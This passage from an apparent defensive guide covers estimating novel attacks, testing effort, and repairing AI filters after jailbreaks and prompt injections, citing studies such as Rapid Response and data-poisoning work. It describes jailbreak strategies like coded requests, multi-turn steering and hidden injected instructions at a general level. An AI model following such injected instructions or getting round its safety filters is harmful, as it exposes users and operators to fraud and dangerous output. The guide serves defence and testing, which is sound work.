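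Incidents aren't independent either. Suppose 120 of the 200 incidents came from two mass campaigns, each with a strategy that appeared nowhere else. Counting each campaign once gives 82 incidents and 20 strategies seen once, which raises the estimate from 9% to 24%. The higher figure is more useful for predicting what the next attacker will do.

Biased reporting is harder to fix. The formula estimates the chance that the next *recorded* incident will be new. If a fifth of all attacks use strategies that the team's monitoring never detects, none of them will be in the record and the estimate will still be 9%. But the chance that the next attack uses an unseen strategy would be 20% + (80% × 9%), or about 27%.

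A team that knows how its data is biased can correct for the bias by weighting its findings, as Pinterest does with its samples and Li and colleagues do with test tasks. Nobody knows what share of attacks journalists cover, so a team can't correct a collection of news stories this way.

A team that checks the estimate every week and stops as soon as it looks low may stop too early, because a low value will sometimes appear by chance. Li and colleagues designed a bound that remains valid however often a team checks it. In their test on records of people using coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. Few teams have that many recorded attacks. The method also ignores how much harm an attack does, so it gives the same weight to a new way to send spam as to a new way to empty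 a bank account.

For these reasons, 9% is best read as a rough minimum until attackers next change their methods. It is most useful when the team recalculates it after each major fix, using only incidents that happened after that fix.

### Dividing the testing effort

How much time a team should spend on unknown attacks depends on more than their estimated 9% share of attacks. Defences usually work less well on attacks they weren't designed for. If the product misses 2% of known attacks and 40% of new ones, new attacks account for about two-thirds of misses. But a team may spend a day searching for unknown attacks and find nothing, while a day spent on a known weakness usually produces a fix.

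The split between testing for reported attacks and looking for new ones should depend on how easily attackers can practise, how much harm one success could do and how much history the product has. The shares below are starting points based on judgement, not measurement. They refer to people's time, since rerunning an automated suite of old attacks takes little effort and every team should do it.

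| Product | Can attackers practise in private? | Worst likely harm from one attack | History | Known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private phishing detector | Hardly | Stolen passwords | Years | 80 / 20 |
| Antivirus product on public sale | Yes | Ransomware across a company | Years | 50 / 50 |
| New assistant that reads email and makes payments | Yes | Large fraudulent transfers | None | 30 / 70 |

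Time set aside to look for unknown attacks should go to human testers and search programs that can use details of the defence and revise their attempts. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a way to choose between these sources by estimating which is most likely to produce something new. Suppose human testers have found 40 working attacks, ten of them using strategies that the testers found only once, while a search program has found 400, with 12 such strategies. These shares estimate the chance that each source's next success will use a new strategy, about 25% for the testers and 3% for the program. If each human success costs ten times as much, the program still finds new strategies for less money.

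The team should write down in advance what evidence would make it change how it divides its time between known and unknown attacks. If it expects 9 of the next 100 incidents to use new strategies and finds 25, it should spend more time on unknown attacks. It should do the same after a single damaging attack that none of its tests resembled. If attacks already in its test suite keep causing most of the harm, it should spend more time on known attacks.

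If testers find no new attacks for six months, the product may be strong or the testers may be weak. The team can check by giving the testers an older version with a serious weakness that they don't know about. If they find the weakness, the team has a reason to reduce the search. If they miss it, the team needs better testers or more time before it can conclude anything from their failure to break the current version.

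## Changing the defence after an incident

When an attack gets through, retraining the model is often the wrong repair. For example, a better face matcher would not have stopped the man who used wigs and a forged licence to get past ID.me.

### Matching the repair to the failure

| What the incident shows | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks share an account, an address or a supplier | Block that account or route | Innocent users of the route lose access, and attackers may find another |
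| The attack sits in a part of the input that the product doesn't need | Clean the input | Some legitimate content disappears too |
| The attacker fooled the model, and the model had enough access to do damage | Limit what the system may do | Users lose features or have to approve more actions |
| The model misjudges a whole kind of input | Retrain the model | New data, computing time and often more false alarms |
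| The input alone doesn't contain enough information to decide | Add human review | Staff time and delay |

Blocking accounts works best when they are hard to replace. Facebook's layers of checks restrict what a spammer can do with a new account, but on a service that lets anyone sign up with an email address, blocking may delay an attacker by only a few minutes.

Cleaning the input is a suitable defence against hidden instructions. An assistant that receives only the text a person can see would avoid most of the injections found on public web pages, but it would also lose image descriptions and other hidden text that some tasks need.

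Limiting what an agent can do makes sense because no model resists every prompt injection. An assistant that summarises a calendar doesn't need permission to email files, for example. The team can also require the user to confirm risky actions, although people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them.

Retraining suits disguised words, since users keep inventing new spellings. Sometimes the model also needs a new design, as with RETVec in Gmail.

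Human review is easy to add, but staffing it is expensive. Reviewing the phishing detector's 9,174 uncertain pages in a month, at one minute each, would take about 153 hours. That is roughly one full-time job, so a repair that doubled the queue would require a second analyst.

A team can use a quick repair while it prepares a lasting one. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the assistant in Gmail and Docs. Engineers first change the settings that control user confirmation, suspicious links and the tools the assistant may use in sequence. They can also block an attack's exact wording with a pattern rule. Meanwhile, they generate variants of the attack, retrain their filters on some and keep others for testing.

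Temporary blocks can last longer than users would like. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model as a precaution. People with ordinary questions about their lab results often got the weaker model until August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a narrower filter had reduced these diversions by about 85%.

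The team also has to decide how urgent the repair is. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks for hacking by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily attackers can find them. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest initial rating, regardless of the other three factors.

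### Learning from a single example

The clearest test of learning from a few attacks comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They wanted to know whether a company that had seen one successful jailbreak could block others of the same kind. Their most effective method had four steps:

1. Someone identifies a successful jailbreak, possibly after the harmful answer has reached the user.
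2. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. The researchers generated 1,000 of these for each strategy.
3. The company retrains its input filter, a separate model that checks prompts before the main model answers. The training data combines the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. It adjusts the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about the same share of harmless prompts as before.

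The researchers tested six jailbreak strategies on the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The strategies included writing requests in code, leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several messages, and filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that the defence had not seen. For coded requests, training used number codes or shifted letters, while the test of unseen variants used Morse code.

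They compared five ways of using the examples.

| Method | Result after one or more examples of each strategy |
|---|---|
| Retrain the input filter | After one example, attack success fell more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on unseen variants |
| Write pattern rules that block matching text | After one example, success fell more than 15-fold on the same strategies; much weaker on unseen variants |
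| Train a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on unseen variants |
| Show the filter the five most similar known attacks | Lost less of its effect on unseen variants than the two methods above |
| Add a safety reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes worked better on unseen variants than on the original strategies |

The 240-fold figure is less precise than it looks. The researchers tested 100 requests for each strategy and model, which gave about 1,700 attempts after they excluded one combination that never worked. A 240-fold fall therefore leaves at most about seven successes, and a few more or fewer would change the figure considerably. The result for unseen variants is more useful to a defender, because attackers are likely to alter a jailbreak once it stops working.

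Pattern rules probably generalised worse because they match the text of an attack rather than its purpose. A rule that blocks long strings of numbers does not block a request written in Morse code. A retrained filter can learn that a coded request is suspicious in itself, especially if it has seen many examples.

When the researchers retrained the filter on copies of the single observed jailbreak, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across the original strategies and unseen variants. When they used the full set of generated examples, the rate was about 1.3%.

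To measure how the defences affected harmless users, Peng and colleagues counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five methods increased refusals, and retraining the filter increased them least. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it likely contains few harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A company whose customers ask about chemistry or computer security would probably see more false alarms than the researchers did.

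### Rapid response in use

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the method as part of the safeguards against people using its models to develop biological weapons, and sets a target of strengthening the filters within days to weeks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier filter. The company split the prompts by date, trained a filter on variants from the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test is more realistic than the original study because people wrote the later attacks themselves, although many of these people had probably also contributed to the earlier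 half.

Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days. Anthropic could accept that delay because it expected anyone developing a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can do serious harm. It may also be inadequate for an agent that can empty a bank account in one payment, so the agent's owner should set limits on it before any attack happens.

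In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found by outside testers, but that the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. It did not publish the repair times.

The company has also changed the design of its filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first check that uses little computation. It examines the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger filter, which reads both the questions and the answers. The new design adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses far fewer requests than the previous one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

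It can be hard to judge whether a repair was worth its side effects, as an example from June 2026 shows. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic did not say how much more often. It had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the jailbreak would presumably get a low rating on Anthropic's draft scale. But the company had other reasons to act, because the US government had imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic had suspended the model.

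The Chinese security company Sangfor has automated more of the process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones, and retrains the filter with them.

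Between April and June 2026, this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models wrote poorly, which staff had to handle themselves. The six threats that the researchers studied took 16 to 24 hours each, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

The harmless examples were especially useful for role-play jailbreaks, where counting only missed attacks would have shown almost no improvement from the repair. The original filter caught 97% of the harmful prompts in that test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The repaired filter caught about 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

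Sangfor releases a new version automatically only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower the score. The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so five updates could lose a total of 25 points on an old threat without breaking the rule. In practice, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five updates. Still, a team that copies the rule should also compare each version with the best earlier score on each threat.

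An automatic repair also depends on noticing the failure. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from prompts unlike those in its training data. In Ming and colleagues' tests, the filter learned to recognise new jailbreaks but never reacted to two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text. Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling.

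### When attackers supply the data

Some incident data comes from attackers. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that people who supply the attacks can corrupt a rapid response pipeline. The older VirusTotal case involved a similar risk. A team that learns from incidents needs three precautions.

The team should first check where each report came from by recording who sent it, reproducing the attack and looking for links between accounts that report similar things. It should also review the generated examples before training on them, because they can be wrong even when nobody intends harm. One of the "jailbreaks" generated for Peng and colleagues' study asked only for a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A filter trained on many examples like this would learn to block harmless requests.

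The second is to limit how much of the training data can come from any one source. If a team has one example of each of six strategies and generates 1,000 variants of each, whoever supplied one example accounts for a sixth of the attack data. The team should therefore apply the limit after generating variants, and count linked accounts as one source. The limit can slow the response to an attack that only one person has reported, but employees can avoid this delay by reproducing the attack in their own words and generating variants from that version.

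The third precaution is to keep a trusted test set that outsiders can't influence and that the team never uses for training. It should contain both attacks and harmless inputs, and the team should report results separately for each subject, language and major customer. If a new filter wrongly blocks 20% of messages from a customer who sends 1% of the traffic, the overall false alarm rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

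People should also approve what enters the training data. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming each threat and preparing the examples, and the company keeps this step because it makes the system harder to poison.

### Checking that the repair worked

The team should start by replaying the original attack against the whole product, through every route users have. In February 2026, Anthropic said it regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service, Amazon's and Google's to check that the filters blocked the same content on each. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The regular tests apparently didn't cover that route. A list of every way to reach the model, including internal tools, would help a team avoid the same mistake.

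Next, the team should run variants of the attack that it did not use for training. This is as important for weak attacks as for strong ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers used an automated system to develop a less effective jailbreak into one that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. If a repair stops only the original wording, an attacker could still develop the attack in the same way.

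Incidents that arrive after the repair are an even better test. The team should report false alarms alongside the results. Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each new defence, which separates the defence's effect from that of other changes. A team can do something similar with live traffic by running the old version in the background without letting it block anything. If the new version catches an attack that the old one would have let through, that is direct evidence that the repair works.

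It is harder to tell how attackers have responded. Suppose an anti-phishing team starts with the invented numbers from the priority score example and improves its detection of pages with no logo. The table shows three possible results a month later. The team counts only the pages it blocked or heard about from customers.

| Result | Pages with no logo (missed) | Pages with QR codes (missed) | Total missed |
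|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 300 (60) | 20 (10) | 70 |
| A | 290 (5) | 20 (10) | 15 |
| B | 40 (1) | 270 (135) | 136 |
| C | 40 (1) | 20 (10) | 11 |

In result A, phishers are still trying the old method and mostly failing, which is the best evidence that the repair works. In result B, they have probably moved to QR codes, and almost twice as many pages get through as before. The repair still works as intended, but the engineers now need to work on QR codes.

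Result C has the fewest known misses but is the hardest to interpret. The phishers may have given up, chosen another company's customers, or found a method that the team can't see. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in February 2026, when its search of private forums had found no jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of dangerous biology or chemistry questions. It acknowledged that there might be none, or that its investigators might not have reached the places where people shared them. Checking past conversations for jailbreaks might have helped to settle the question, but Anthropic had given this less priority because it had not found the results useful enough.

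The phishing team can investigate result C by checking a sample of the pages its detector passed and asking other companies whether they have seen more phishing since the repair. If they have, and the sample contains no attacks, the phishers have probably moved to easier targets. They may come back if a later update weakens the detector, so the team should keep the old attack in its test suite.
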